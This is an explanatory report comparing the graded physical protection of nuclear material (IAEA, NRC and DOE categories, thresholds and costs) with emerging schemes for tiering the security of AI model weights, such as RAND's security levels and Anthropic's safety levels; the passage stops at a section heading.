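# Grading the protection of AI model weights: nuclear material categories and capability tiers compared

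## What graded protection is and what has to be decided to apply it

Graded protection means guarding an object more strongly the more harm its theft would do. Nuclear security has long followed this rule, which it calls the graded approach. States sort nuclear material into three categories and guard most strictly the material that would be most useful in a bomb. In September 2001, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, adopted twelve fundamental principles of physical protection, including the graded approach. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the twelve then became part of the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which extended that treaty to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection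 of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), the fifth revision of advice first published in 1975, gives governments the practical detail.

Since 2023, AI developers have tried to grade the protection of model weights in a similar way. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. The nuclear scheme uses properties that an inspector can measure by weighing and assaying the material. Nobody has yet settled which property of a model to use instead.

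### Why defenders do not guard everything equally

Protection is graded partly because guarding everything as strictly as the most dangerous item would be expensive. According to training slides by Sandia National Laboratories, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2012), defenders must detect, delay and respond to a thief in less time than the thief needs to finish. This takes sensors, barriers and an armed force nearby. Sites therefore nest their secure areas, with the least sensitive material in the outer ring and the most sensitive in the innermost. An operator who put low-enriched uranium in the innermost ring would be paying for a vault to hold material that nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further.

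The strongest protection may not yet be available for AI models. The US research organisation RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Developers sell access to their models over the internet. If RAND was right, requiring the top grade of protection for every model would have forced them to stop selling that access.

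Protection also burdens the people who work with the protected object. In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the controls it was planning for its next tier of protection. An employee who needed access to weights would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and answer a prompt on a hardware device, and the access would then expire. Every staff computer would run only approved software. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect a related asset, the know-how behind models. The researchers found that their two lowest levels of protection add little to ordinary good practice, while the two highest involve shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect the strain to be worse for know-how than for weights, which can be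 kept in one place rather than in people's heads. Even for weights, few research organisations would accept anything close to this for every model they have trained.

Staff attention is also limited. The Sandia slides include the maxim "An alarm without assessment is not detection." A person has to look at each alarm and decide what it means, so a site that puts alarms on everything uses much of its staff's attention on things not worth stealing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) is based on similar reasoning. The company wants its strictest safeguards on the models that pose the greatest risk, and more flexibility for the rest.

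Unlike uniform protection, however, graded protection depends on judging which objects are dangerous, and grading a dangerous object too low leaves it poorly protected. The usual remedy is to assume the worst when in doubt. RAND suggested that developers could apply strong measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed, and Anthropic undertook in 2024 to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless the company could show that it had not. This is sensible, but it reduces the savings from grading, because each model a developer cannot assess with confidence goes into the higher tier, which brings the scheme closer to uniform protection.

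### What a thief gains

Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction that drives a nuclear explosion. The kinds that matter for physical protection are plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Producing them takes enrichment plants, or reactors together with chemical separation plants, and almost no group other than a state could build these. Theft avoids the need for these facilities, but someone must still turn the stolen metal, powder or fuel into a working device, which is much easier with some forms than with others. Quantity also matters, because a few grams of plutonium are not enough for a bomb. A thief without the skill to build a bomb could still scatter the material, which the IAEA's recommendations treat as a separate danger. Regular stocktaking can reveal a theft, and recovering missing material is one of the four objectives that the IAEA sets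 for a state's protection regime.

A model's weights, as RAND uses the term, are all the parameters it learns in training. They are stored as a file, and stealing them means copying that file without permission. RAND put the size of leading models in the terabytes. Producing the file is expensive, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure that existed before training. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say theft gives "immediate, deployable capability", since the thief can run the model and train it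 further without doing any research. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the stolen copy.

An advanced attacker can break in, copy the weights and leave the original unaltered, so the owner may never find out, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of the RAND work. Nor can anyone be sure of recovering every copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cited concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A state that grades nuclear material too low can still search for what goes missing, but a developer that grades a model too low probably has no such second chance.

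### The five decisions

Anyone who sets up a graded scheme, for any kind of object, has to settle five matters.

1. Which property to measure. The property should track the harm that theft would cause, and an outsider should be able to check it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts material by its potential for use in weapons, or "strategic significance", as the NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material* puts it, and in practice regulators read this off the type and mass of the material. For weights, the two requirements pull apart. The amount of computation that went into training is fairly easy to count but only loosely connected with harm. What the model can do is much closer to the harm, and much harder to test.

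2. Where the thresholds lie. Danger usually rises by degrees, while tiers go up in steps. Two kilograms of fresh plutonium fall in Category I and slightly less falls in Category II, although the difference in danger is negligible. Defenders put up with this because guards and budgets need a definite instruction. The steps may fit AI less well. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define each level's tests one level ahead, on the ground that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels.

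3. What protection each tier demands. The author of a scheme can list measures, such as fences, vetting and a rule that two people must be present. Or the author can describe an attacker whom the defence must defeat and leave the choice of measures to the operator. An inspector can tick off a list, but lists go out of date. A standard based on an attacker lasts longer, and checking it means judging how a contest would turn out.

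4. Who assigns the tier and who checks the protection. For nuclear material the responsibility rests with the state, which issues licences, inspects sites and imposes penalties. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company assigns the tier to its own models. An owner who grades its own property has a plain interest in a low grade, because a high one costs money and slows work down.

5. How an object changes tier. The object itself may change, as when an operator processes material into another form or a developer trains a model further. The world around it may also change. Anthropic (2023) allowed for a model to drop a tier if defences against biological or cyber attack improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available anyway. It ruled out a drop on the ground that competitors' models were just as dangerous, to avoid a race to the bottom. Publication is the extreme case: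 once a developer has released a model's weights to everyone, RAND notes, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

Biological laboratories are a more familiar example of all five. The US National Institutes of Health sort disease agents into four risk groups by how serious a disease they cause, whether treatment exists and how far the danger reaches beyond the infected person. The thresholds are set in words rather than numbers. Labfolder's *Environmental, Health & Safety*, a software company's guide, reproduces the definitions. Risk Group 2 covers agents whose diseases are rarely serious, Risk Group 3 covers serious or lethal diseases that may have a treatment, and Risk Group 4 covers those that usually have none. There are four biosafety levels of protection, each a set of procedures and containment measures. Institutional biosafety committees do much of the checking;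 CenterWatch's *Ask the Experts* (2024) discusses their reviews of DNA and RNA therapies. The committees have some room for judgement because the US biosafety manual is guidance, not regulation, as Paul Meechan, one of its editors, stressed in the National Academies' *Workshop Discussion*.

Agents routinely move between tiers in this field. The procedure, the volume or the host organism can push a Risk Group 2 agent into Biosafety Level 3 practices, according to SciSure's *Biosafety Risk Assessment*, another vendor's guide. The property used to assign tiers can also change. SciSure reports that in July 2026 the US government replaced its oversight policy for high-risk biological research, moving from a list of pathogens to a definition based on consequences.

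### Scales of hazard and scales of protection

A risk group grades hazard, or how dangerous an organism is, while a biosafety level grades protection, or how strong a laboratory's containment is. Both scales run from 1 to 4, which makes them easy to confuse. St. Olaf College's laboratory safety guide, *Risk Groups*, warns that the two correlate but are not equal, and that a risk assessment has to establish how closely they match in a given case. Stronger containment does not change the hazard of the organism itself, so baker's yeast is still harmless in a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory.

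A graded scheme links the two scales with a rule that assigns each hazard tier, *h*, a required level of protection, *r(h)*. A site holding an object in tier *h* complies if its actual level of protection, *p*, is at least *r(h)*. Any of *h*, the rule *r* and *p* can change while the other two stay the same. A new test may show that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, which raises *h*. A regulator may decide that a tier needs stronger protection, which raises *r* for that tier. Defences may decay or attackers may improve, which lowers *p* even if nobody at the site has changed anything.

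Much of the confusion about "levels" for AI comes from giving *h* and *r(h)* the same name. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on biosafety levels. A footnote defined "ASL-3" mainly as a set of safety measures, but also allowed the label for a model that needs those measures. The main text instead defined the levels by what the models could do. So "ASL-3" could refer either to a model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or to security good enough to keep most non-state attackers away from the weights.

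In October 2024 Anthropic separated the hazard a model poses from the safeguards applied to it. From then on ASL referred only to safeguards, and the hazard was described by a capability threshold, meaning a stated ability to cause or enable serious harm that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Under the 2024 policy Anthropic might put a model behind ASL-3 protection because tests had shown it to be dangerous or because the company could not rule that out, and a reader cannot tell which from the label alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) narrows ASL further, to the protections in place on existing models. For future capabilities, the company found fixed lists of controls too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk.

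RAND's five security levels, the other scale in common use, grade only protection. A level expresses how capable an attacker a developer could stop from stealing its weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies stand at or just below level 3. That number is a value of *p* and does not measure how dangerous their models are. RAND left *r(h)* open on purpose. Its 2024 report lists considerations that bear on the choice of level, such as a model's capabilities and whether comparable ones are already available elsewhere, but does not turn them into a rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call their extension of the framework descriptive, a way to work out what it would take to stop a given attacker if an organisation wants to. A developer could therefore know its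 security level without knowing whether it is high enough.

The NRC also uses the same labels for two things, applying Categories I, II and III to both nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. This causes little confusion because the regulations specify what each category requires, so anyone who knows a material's category can look up the protection it must have.

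## How nuclear material is sorted into categories and what each category demands

The category of a batch of nuclear material depends on which fissile isotope it contains, how concentrated that isotope is, how much of it there is, and how much radiation the batch gives off. An inspector can measure all four and look up the category in a table. The table comes from the IAEA's 2011 recommendations, and the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, in the US export regulations, reprints it with its footnotes.

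| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | At least 2 kg | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, unirradiated, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | At least 5 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, unirradiated, in uranium enriched to 10% or more but less than 20% | None | At least 10 kg | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
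| Uranium-235, unirradiated, in uranium enriched above the natural level but less than 10% | None | None | At least 10 kg |
| Irradiated fuel | None | Depleted or natural uranium, thorium, or fuel with less than 10% fissile content | None |

The uranium-235 masses exclude the other isotopes in the uranium, as the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* makes clear for the American version of the scheme. (SNM is special nuclear material, the US legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.) About 5.4 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment contains 5 kg of uranium-235, as does 25 kg at 20%.

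The footnotes change how the rows apply. Plutonium is exempt if more than 80% of it is the isotope plutonium-238. "Unirradiated" includes material that has been in a reactor but now gives off no more than 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation dose). Fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into a reactor may drop one category for as long as its radiation stays above that level. The row for irradiated fuel reflects the needs of international transport, and a state may choose another category for such fuel domestically. Natural uranium, depleted uranium, thorium and amounts too small for Category III have no category, and their owners need only follow "prudent management practice".

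### The physical reason for each property

The mass thresholds are loosely related to critical mass, the smallest amount of a material that can keep a chain reaction going. Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues (1998), in *Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233*, put the critical mass of a bare metal sphere at about 16 kg for uranium-233 and about 48 kg for uranium-235. They also describe uranium-233 as similar to weapons-grade plutonium for weapon design, which is consistent with the two materials having the same thresholds.

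Category I starts well below these masses, and also below the amounts that the IAEA assumes a bomb would take. Those amounts are 8 kg of plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy group, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to Forsberg and colleagues. To reach the IAEA's plutonium figure, a thief would have to empty at least five stores that each held slightly less than 2 kg.

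Enrichment matters because most natural uranium is uranium-238, which dilutes the uranium-235 and makes a bomb larger and harder to design. By the calculations in the same report, the critical mass rises to about 750 kg at 20% enrichment, and below 5.4% no quantity of metal is enough. A thief with less enriched uranium would have to enrich it first. Forsberg and colleagues judged that a fairly small plant could enrich 10 to 20% uranium to weapons grade, and that many countries could build one but no terrorist group could. Uranium enriched to less than 10% would require a large plant that would be very difficult to hide.

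The amount of enrichment work still to do is less reassuring. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper on the Australian foreign ministry's website, follows 5,640 kg of natural uranium through enrichment. Enriching it to 93% yields 25 kg of product and requires 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The plant has done 3,180 of those units, or 64%, by the time the uranium reaches 3.6%, a typical level for power reactor fuel, and 90% of the work by the time it reaches 19.9%.

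The table makes more sense if the expected thief has no enrichment plant, because such a thief could not finish enriching the uranium, however much of the work had already been done. A government with a plant could gain a great deal from stolen reactor fuel. Minogue and Dircks (1979) raised this possibility in *Physical Protection of Category II and III Material*, when they asked the NRC's commissioners to approve protection for the lower categories. They argued that someone could steal low-enriched uranium for a foreign government and smuggle it out of the United States for enrichment.

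The radiation footnote allows a lower category for very radioactive material because such material injures anyone who handles it without heavy shielding. The IAEA has had this allowance since 1977, according to *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010). In the 2011 revision, the IAEA kept the allowance but asked states to think carefully before using it if their attackers might be willing to die. That caution seems right. A dose of 4 or 5 grays is often fatal, but at the threshold of 1 gray per hour it takes hours to build up, and an attacker who did not expect to survive could do a lot in that time. Everton and colleagues warned that sites which had relied on the allowance might need significant new barriers and systems if their material moved up a category.

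Plutonium-238 is exempt because its decay produces enough heat to complicate weapon design. Every other mixture of plutonium isotopes counts the same, although some are much better suited to weapons. The Australian paper explains this as a policy choice, made because someone could in theory build a nuclear explosive from any grade of plutonium, even if its yield were unpredictable.

The table doesn't account for chemical form, so a kilogram of plutonium counts the same whether it is pure metal or mixed into a compound. The US Department of Energy accounts for form with a separate grade, called the attractiveness level, which reflects how directly a material could be used.

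Nor does the table give any credit for diluting uranium-233. Forsberg and colleagues found that uranium with 12% uranium-233 is about as hard to use in a weapon as uranium with 20% uranium-235, yet 2 kg of uranium-233 is in Category I however dilute it is. They proposed treating a mixture as unusable in weapons if

(mass of uranium-233 + 0.6 × mass of uranium-235) ÷ total mass of uranium < 0.12.

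Their explanation for the gap is largely economic. Enrichment is expensive, so reactor operators wanted to use low-enriched uranium and had good reason to want lighter rules for it. Uranium-233 comes out of irradiated thorium nearly pure, and until the 1990s hardly anyone had a reason to dilute it. A grading scheme for AI models could develop similar gaps, with careful distinctions only for the kinds of model that companies want to use.

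### How the table and the 20% line came about

A panel of experts convened by the IAEA wrote the first version of the guidance in 1972. The IAEA revised it in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2011, according to Sandia National Laboratories, but the categories have hardly changed. *Should INFCIRC/225/Rev.3 Categorization of Nuclear Material Be Revised* (1998) described the category guidance as largely unchanged since 1972 and argued for revising it to deal better with material containing plutonium. The 1993 table, which Forsberg and colleagues reproduce, has the same thresholds as the 2011 version.

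One likely reason is that the table is also part of a treaty. It is the second annex to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature on 3 March 1980 (text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987). The convention came into force in 1987. Everton and colleagues say the drafters took the table from the IAEA's 1977 revision. If the IAEA changed the thresholds on its own, its advice would no longer match the treaty.

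Trade agreements also make the IAEA's recommendations harder to change. The recommendations are not binding by themselves, but all of Australia's agreements to supply uranium require the buyer to apply them, and the United States and Canada have similar provisions. US export rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require the receiving country to give protection at least comparable to the 2011 recommendations. Everton and colleagues urged care with any future revision because it could alter legal obligations in many countries at once.

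The 20% enrichment line is older than the table. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, traced it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had offered to share civil nuclear technology with other countries, and US policy required exported uranium to be "of less than weapons grade", a term nobody had officially defined.

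Hafstad started from a simple principle, that no foreign country should receive enough material for one weapon with a yield of one kiloton. He considered uranium of up to 10% safe in any quantity. Between 10% and 20% he thought it acceptable only if a country's total holding stayed below a limit, which was 31 kg of uranium at 20%. Making a weapon from that would "require the utmost ingenuity", he wrote, but he did not rule it out. (His 31 kg and the 750 kg critical mass are compatible, because he was estimating the minimum for the most economical type of weapon, while the larger figure is for a bare sphere.)

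He went as high as 20% enrichment because fuel at that level needed only about 20 to 25% more uranium-235 than the fuel in American research reactors. Foreign buyers would therefore pay little more for reactors that were almost as useful.

The limit on quantity did not last. A typical exported reactor held 20 to 30 kg of uranium enriched to 20% in its core, so one reactor and its first refuelling could exceed the limit. In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit as well and began to export weapons-grade uranium, almost 18 tonnes by 1978. When it started converting reactors back to low-enriched fuel that year, it restored the 20% limit but not the limit on quantity. Today, 31 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20% falls in Category III because it contains about 6 kg of uranium-235.

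Forsberg and colleagues say that "technical and political judgements" fixed the 20% line, because there is no clear line in weapons physics. It has still organised nuclear policy for decades, which suggests that a threshold for AI models could be useful even if it rests partly on judgement. The loss of Hafstad's second condition is a reason for caution, because he considered 20% acceptable only with both limits in place.

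### Adding materials together

The table has no row for a store that holds both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The NRC deals with such stores by adding the materials together, with a heavier weight for the ones that are more useful in a bomb. For Category I the sum, in grams, is

uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium),

where the uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more. A total of 5,000 g or more is a formula quantity, and it puts the store in Category I.

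Suppose a laboratory has 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kg of plutonium. Each would be in Category II by itself, because the Category I thresholds are 5 kg for uranium-235 and 2 kg for plutonium. With plutonium weighted by 2.5, the combined total is 3,000 + 2.5 × 1,000 = 5,500 g, which exceeds 5,000 g, so the laboratory has a Category I holding. Adding up smaller amounts in this way is called roll-up.

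The weight of 2.5 is the ratio of the two Category I thresholds, 5,000 g and 2,000 g. The Category II thresholds are 1,000 g and 500 g, so the NRC uses a weight of 2, and a mixture qualifies if its weighted total is more than 1,000 g. A store with 600 g of uranium-235 and 300 g of plutonium has a weighted total of 1,200 g and is in Category II, although each material alone would be in Category III. Both Category III thresholds are 15 g, so the weight is 1.

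The laboratory in the first example could return to Category II by removing just over 200 g of plutonium, but the remaining material would be nearly as useful to a thief as before. Minogue and Dircks made the same point about the rules in force in 1979, when the NRC had no specific physical protection requirements for less than a formula quantity. They considered 4.9 kg on the formula scale "almost as important" as 5.0 kg and noted that a thief could collect a formula quantity through several smaller thefts.

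Protection requirements also depend on which stores the regulator adds together. Universities in the 1970s owned many sealed plutonium-beryllium sources, most containing between 16 and 161 g of plutonium each. Their combined plutonium might have been worth protecting, but a thief who wanted 2 kg would have had to rob many widely separated sites without anyone noticing. Minogue and Dircks proposed to exempt the sources, on condition that no licensee accumulated more than 500 g of plutonium in this form. They said the reasoning behind the exemption no longer held above that amount.

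### What each category requires

The requirements accumulate from Category III up to Category I. The Convention sets them out for material in storage during an international shipment, and FindLaw reproduces the text from the US regulations.

- Category III material must be in an area with controlled access.
- Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with a limited number of controlled entry points. An area with equivalent protection is also acceptable.
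- Category I material needs all of this, and only people whose trustworthiness has been established may enter. The guards must be in close communication with a response force, and the measures should aim to detect and prevent any assault, unauthorised access or removal.

At permanent sites, the category determines which of the nested secure areas holds the material. According to the Sandia slides, Category III material goes in the limited access area, Category II in the protected area and Category I in the inner area. The limited access area was new in 2011, but Everton and colleagues expected most sites to need few changes to create one because their ordinary perimeter fence would do.

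Category I also differs in purpose. Protection of a formula quantity has to prevent theft, whereas Minogue and Dircks described their proposals for Categories II and III as measures to detect it. The proposals were therefore light. Guards at a Category II site would search packages and vehicles at random on the way out. The NRC's staff had first proposed entry searches too, but dropped them because they mainly serve to find sabotage equipment, and the rules dealt only with theft. Some licensees feared that everyone who entered the controlled area would need a full background investigation. The staff replied that managers could screen people using what they already knew about them.

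For transport, the Convention requires the sender, carrier and receiver of Category II or III material to agree in advance on when, where and how they will transfer responsibility for it. A Category I shipment also needs escorts who watch it constantly and can contact a response force. Natural uranium has no category, but shipments over 500 kg still require advance notice and confirmation of receipt.

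The remaining part of the protection is accounting, which can reveal thefts that get past guards and fences, such as an employee taking small amounts over a long period. US facilities count their material once a year in Category III, every two to six months in Category II, and every six months in Category I, so stricter categories do not always mean more frequent counts.

The IAEA's inspectors, who check that governments are not diverting civil material into weapons, use a simpler grading. According to the Australian paper, they traditionally aimed to detect diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials in irradiated form within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year.

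### The design basis threat

For Category I material, the operator uses the design basis threat to decide how many guards are enough and how long a door has to hold. The design basis threat is the official description of the attacker that a facility's protection must be able to defeat, and the operator designs and tests the protection against it. If the description includes a group with explosives and help from an employee, for instance, a thick door and a locked gate are inadequate unless they delay that group until the response force arrives.

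The IAEA added the design basis threat to its recommendations in 1999. According to the Sandia slides, a state must have one for Category I material and for facilities where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. For everything else, it may use a threat assessment, a more general evaluation of who might attack and what they could do. Everton and colleagues considered this sensible because defining an attacker in detail takes resources that less sensitive material may not justify. Similarly, Minogue and Dircks saw no need in 1979 to describe the adversary at all for Categories II and III, because their rules for those categories required only detection.

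RAND also defines its security levels for model weights by the attacker each level could stop. For nuclear material, however, a government describes the attacker and can keep that description secret. The US Department of Energy's design basis threat is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it is realistic.

*Nuclear Security* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows how the standard worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California. Livermore had to follow a strategy called denial of task, which required its guards to neutralise any attacker who got hands-on access to the material. Every year the guards fought a team of mock attackers in a force-on-force exercise. The IAEA's recommendations first mentioned such exercises explicitly in 2011, as a way to test the protection of Category I material.

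In December 2006, an exercise at Livermore confirmed that the site could defeat the attacker described in the department's 2003 design basis threat. In April 2008, inspectors tested the guards against the same threat and found significant weaknesses. The material and the threat description had not changed between the two tests, so a successful exercise is probably good evidence for only a limited time.

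The attacker that sites must plan for can also change. In 2005 the Department of Energy issued a new design basis threat with a larger adversary force, and most of its sites had to meet it. Their plutonium was no more dangerous than before and stayed in the same category, but that category now required stronger and more expensive protection.

### What Category I costs and how sites avoid it

Protection below Category I can be cheap. Minogue and Dircks estimated that their rules would cost the average Category II site $1,884 to set up and $4,975 a year to run, in the dollars of the time. For a Category III site, the figures were $910 and $309. These were low estimates of the additional cost. Many universities nevertheless objected that protecting their plutonium-beryllium sources would force them to cut back teaching and research. The exemption for these sources reduced the number of affected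 Category III licensees from about 500 to 61.

Category I costs are much higher. *GAO Finds Mounting Costs, Years-Long Delays Across NNSA Nuclear Projects*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, quotes an unnamed congressional staff member who said that building inside a Category I fence costs four to six times as much as building outside it. The estimate is informal and covers more than security, since such buildings also need heavy shielding and special safety systems. A cost difference that large would still give any site a strong reason to keep as little as possible inside the fence.

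The same article gives the cost of two projects at US weapons sites. The cost of the main building of the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee has risen from about $4.7 billion to $7.45 billion, and a plutonium processing building in South Carolina will cost more than $22 billion. Auditors blamed much of the cost growth across the construction programme on poor forecasting and management, so these totals are a poor guide to what Category I protection costs by itself.

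Sites can avoid these costs by giving up the material. Livermore held about a ton of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in Categories I and II, according to *US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a report by POGO, a campaign group that wanted the material removed. About seven million people lived within 50 miles. In October 2007 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, decided to remove all the Category I material. GAO gives the risks of theft and sabotage and the crowded location as the reasons. Meeting the 2005 design basis threat would have required expensive upgrades to a building that would soon lose its purpose, so the department suspended them, spent the money on removing the material sooner, and let Livermore meet the easier 2003 standard in the meantime.

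Diluting nuclear material is another way to reduce the protection it requires. Forsberg and colleagues wanted a rule for diluted uranium-233 partly because the planned disposal sites had no "guns, gates, and guards" for weapons-usable material. Without such a rule, the government would have had to upgrade those sites. Dilution could also have helped hospitals by reducing the security costs of producing an isotope from uranium-233 that is in trials as a cancer treatment.

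Few civilian operators hold Category I quantities at all. The NRC licenses only two such facilities.

A developer could also reduce the number of places that hold a model's weights, and deleting a surplus copy costs almost nothing.

Consolidating nuclear material is slow. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) found that a Department of Energy committee had spent nearly two years planning to consolidate and dispose of material across the department's sites. It had drafted two of eight intended plans, and no material had moved under them. At Livermore, NNSA aimed to finish by the end of the 2012 fiscal year, but the date depended on funding, whether other sites would take the material, and a limited supply of specialised trucks. Until the last shipment left, the laboratory had to keep enough guards to stop anyone who reached the remaining material.

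## Grading nuclear material by how readily it becomes a weapon

The IAEA's and NRC's categories ignore chemical form, even though it affects how much work a thief would have to do to make a bomb. A thief might put uranium-235 metal straight into a crude bomb, but would first have to extract uranium-235 from a solution and turn it into metal. The NRC's rules also treat more than 5 kg of highly enriched uranium the same whether it is a lump of metal or scattered through a railcar of contaminated soil, according to *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking* (Borchardt, 2009), a paper from the agency's executive director to its commissioners.

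A typical spent fuel assembly contains 4 to 5 kg of plutonium, at least twice the Category I threshold. Its radiation keeps it in a lower category at first, but after many years in storage the radiation falls below the limit for that lower category. On a strict reading, the assembly then needs Category I protection, even though a thief would still have to separate the plutonium from the rest of the fuel.

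The NRC has granted exemptions in many such cases. Borchardt expected new kinds of plant to bring more requests than the staff could handle. Many of the decisions also relied on sensitive or classified information, so the public could not see why a particular site had lighter protection.

### The Department of Energy's five levels

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has considered a material's form and concentration since the 1980s. It gives each material an attractiveness level from A to E, then uses the level and mass to determine its category. The table comes from DOE's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023). Masses are in kilograms, and each range includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

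| Level and typical materials | Plutonium or uranium-233: Category I | Category II | Category III | Uranium-235: Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assembled weapons and test devices | Any amount | None | None | Any amount | None | None |
| B: weapon components, ingots, metal that can be recast | 2 or more | 0.4–2 | 0.2–0.4 | 5 or more | 1–5 | 0.4–1 |
| C: oxides, carbides, fuel elements, solutions of at least 25 g per litre | 6 or more | 2–6 | 0.4–2 | 20 or more | 6–20 | 2–6 |
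| D: solutions of 1 to 25 g per litre, residues that need extensive reprocessing | None | 16 or more | 3–16 | None | 50 or more | 8–50 |
| E: highly irradiated forms, solutions under 1 g per litre, uranium enriched to less than 20% | None | None | None | None | None | None |

Smaller amounts, and all level E material, go into a Category IV that the IAEA's scheme does not have.

The levels reflect how much work a thief would still have to do. Level B material needs only mechanical steps such as casting, level C needs fairly simple chemistry to become metal, and level D needs longer or more complex processing.

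The same 3 kg of plutonium can fall into any of four categories, depending on its form. As a metal weapon component it is level B and in Category I, and as an oxide it is level C and in Category II. Dissolved at 10 g per litre, it fills 300 litres and is level D, in Category III. At 0.5 g per litre it fills 6,000 litres and is in Category IV. The IAEA's table would put all four forms in Category I, unless the material were highly radioactive.

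DOE's table is also more lenient than the IAEA's for uranium just below 20% enrichment. The IAEA puts such uranium in Category II if it contains 10 kg or more of uranium-235, whereas DOE puts any amount of such uranium in Category IV.

If a store holds material at several levels, DOE converts the level C material to its level B equivalent. It divides the mass of plutonium by three and of uranium-235 by four, which are the ratios between the level C and level B thresholds for Category I. A store with 1.5 kg of plutonium metal (level B) and 2.4 kg of plutonium in oxide (level C) has an effective quantity of 1.5 + 2.4/3 = 2.3 kg. This puts the store in Category I, although each part alone would be in Category II. The conversion applies only if the level B material reaches Category III by itself, and the sum never includes level D material.

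DOE categorizes uranium and plutonium separately and applies the stricter category, rather than adding the two quantities together. The NRC would put a laboratory with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium in Category I, but under DOE's 2023 rules it would be in Category II, even if all the material were pure metal. Borchardt reported persistent complaints from other agencies and outside groups that similar material gets different protection depending on who regulates it.

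### How firm the boundaries are

An inspector can measure a material's concentration, but people chose the limits that separate the levels. In *Graded Safeguards* (1994), Wilkey and Crawford called these limits "relatively arbitrary". Wilkey worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, and Crawford worked in DOE's own security office. They accepted the limits as reasonable guides but warned that applying them strictly could give a material a higher level than it deserved.

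The boundary between levels C and D matters most, because level D has no Category I. For solids that contain plutonium, the boundary is 10% fissile material by weight. If a site has 10 kg of plutonium in a solid mixture, at 11% the mixture weighs about 91 kg and is in Category I. At 9% it weighs about 111 kg, only 20 kg more, but is two categories lower, in Category III.

Wilkey and Crawford described three studies that had already departed from the standard result. Two of them, at Sandia and Los Alamos, examined unused reactor fuel in which the uranium was mixed with graphite. DOE's decision tree put this fuel at level C, but the researchers chose level D because of the bulk a thief would have to carry and the need to burn off the graphite before chemical processing. The third study found that pieces of plutonium metal under 5 g do not simply melt together into a larger item, because their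 surfaces oxidise. Such pieces moved from level B to level C.

All three studies lowered the level. DOE was short of high-security storage at the time because retired weapons were coming back and it had no new storage facilities. Sites therefore had a good reason to look for material graded too high, and probably much less reason to look for material graded too low.

Wilkey and Crawford limited this kind of adjustment. They held that the level is a property of the material, so a better vault or alarm may justify relaxing other protection but cannot make the material less attractive. DOE has not strictly followed this principle. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*, DOE's 2019 technical standard allows a site to lower an item's level if moving it takes special tools and the site keeps those tools locked up and alarmed.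 Locking up the tools is a protective measure, so the level in this case depends partly on how the site protects the material.

### The NRC's attempt to grade by attractiveness

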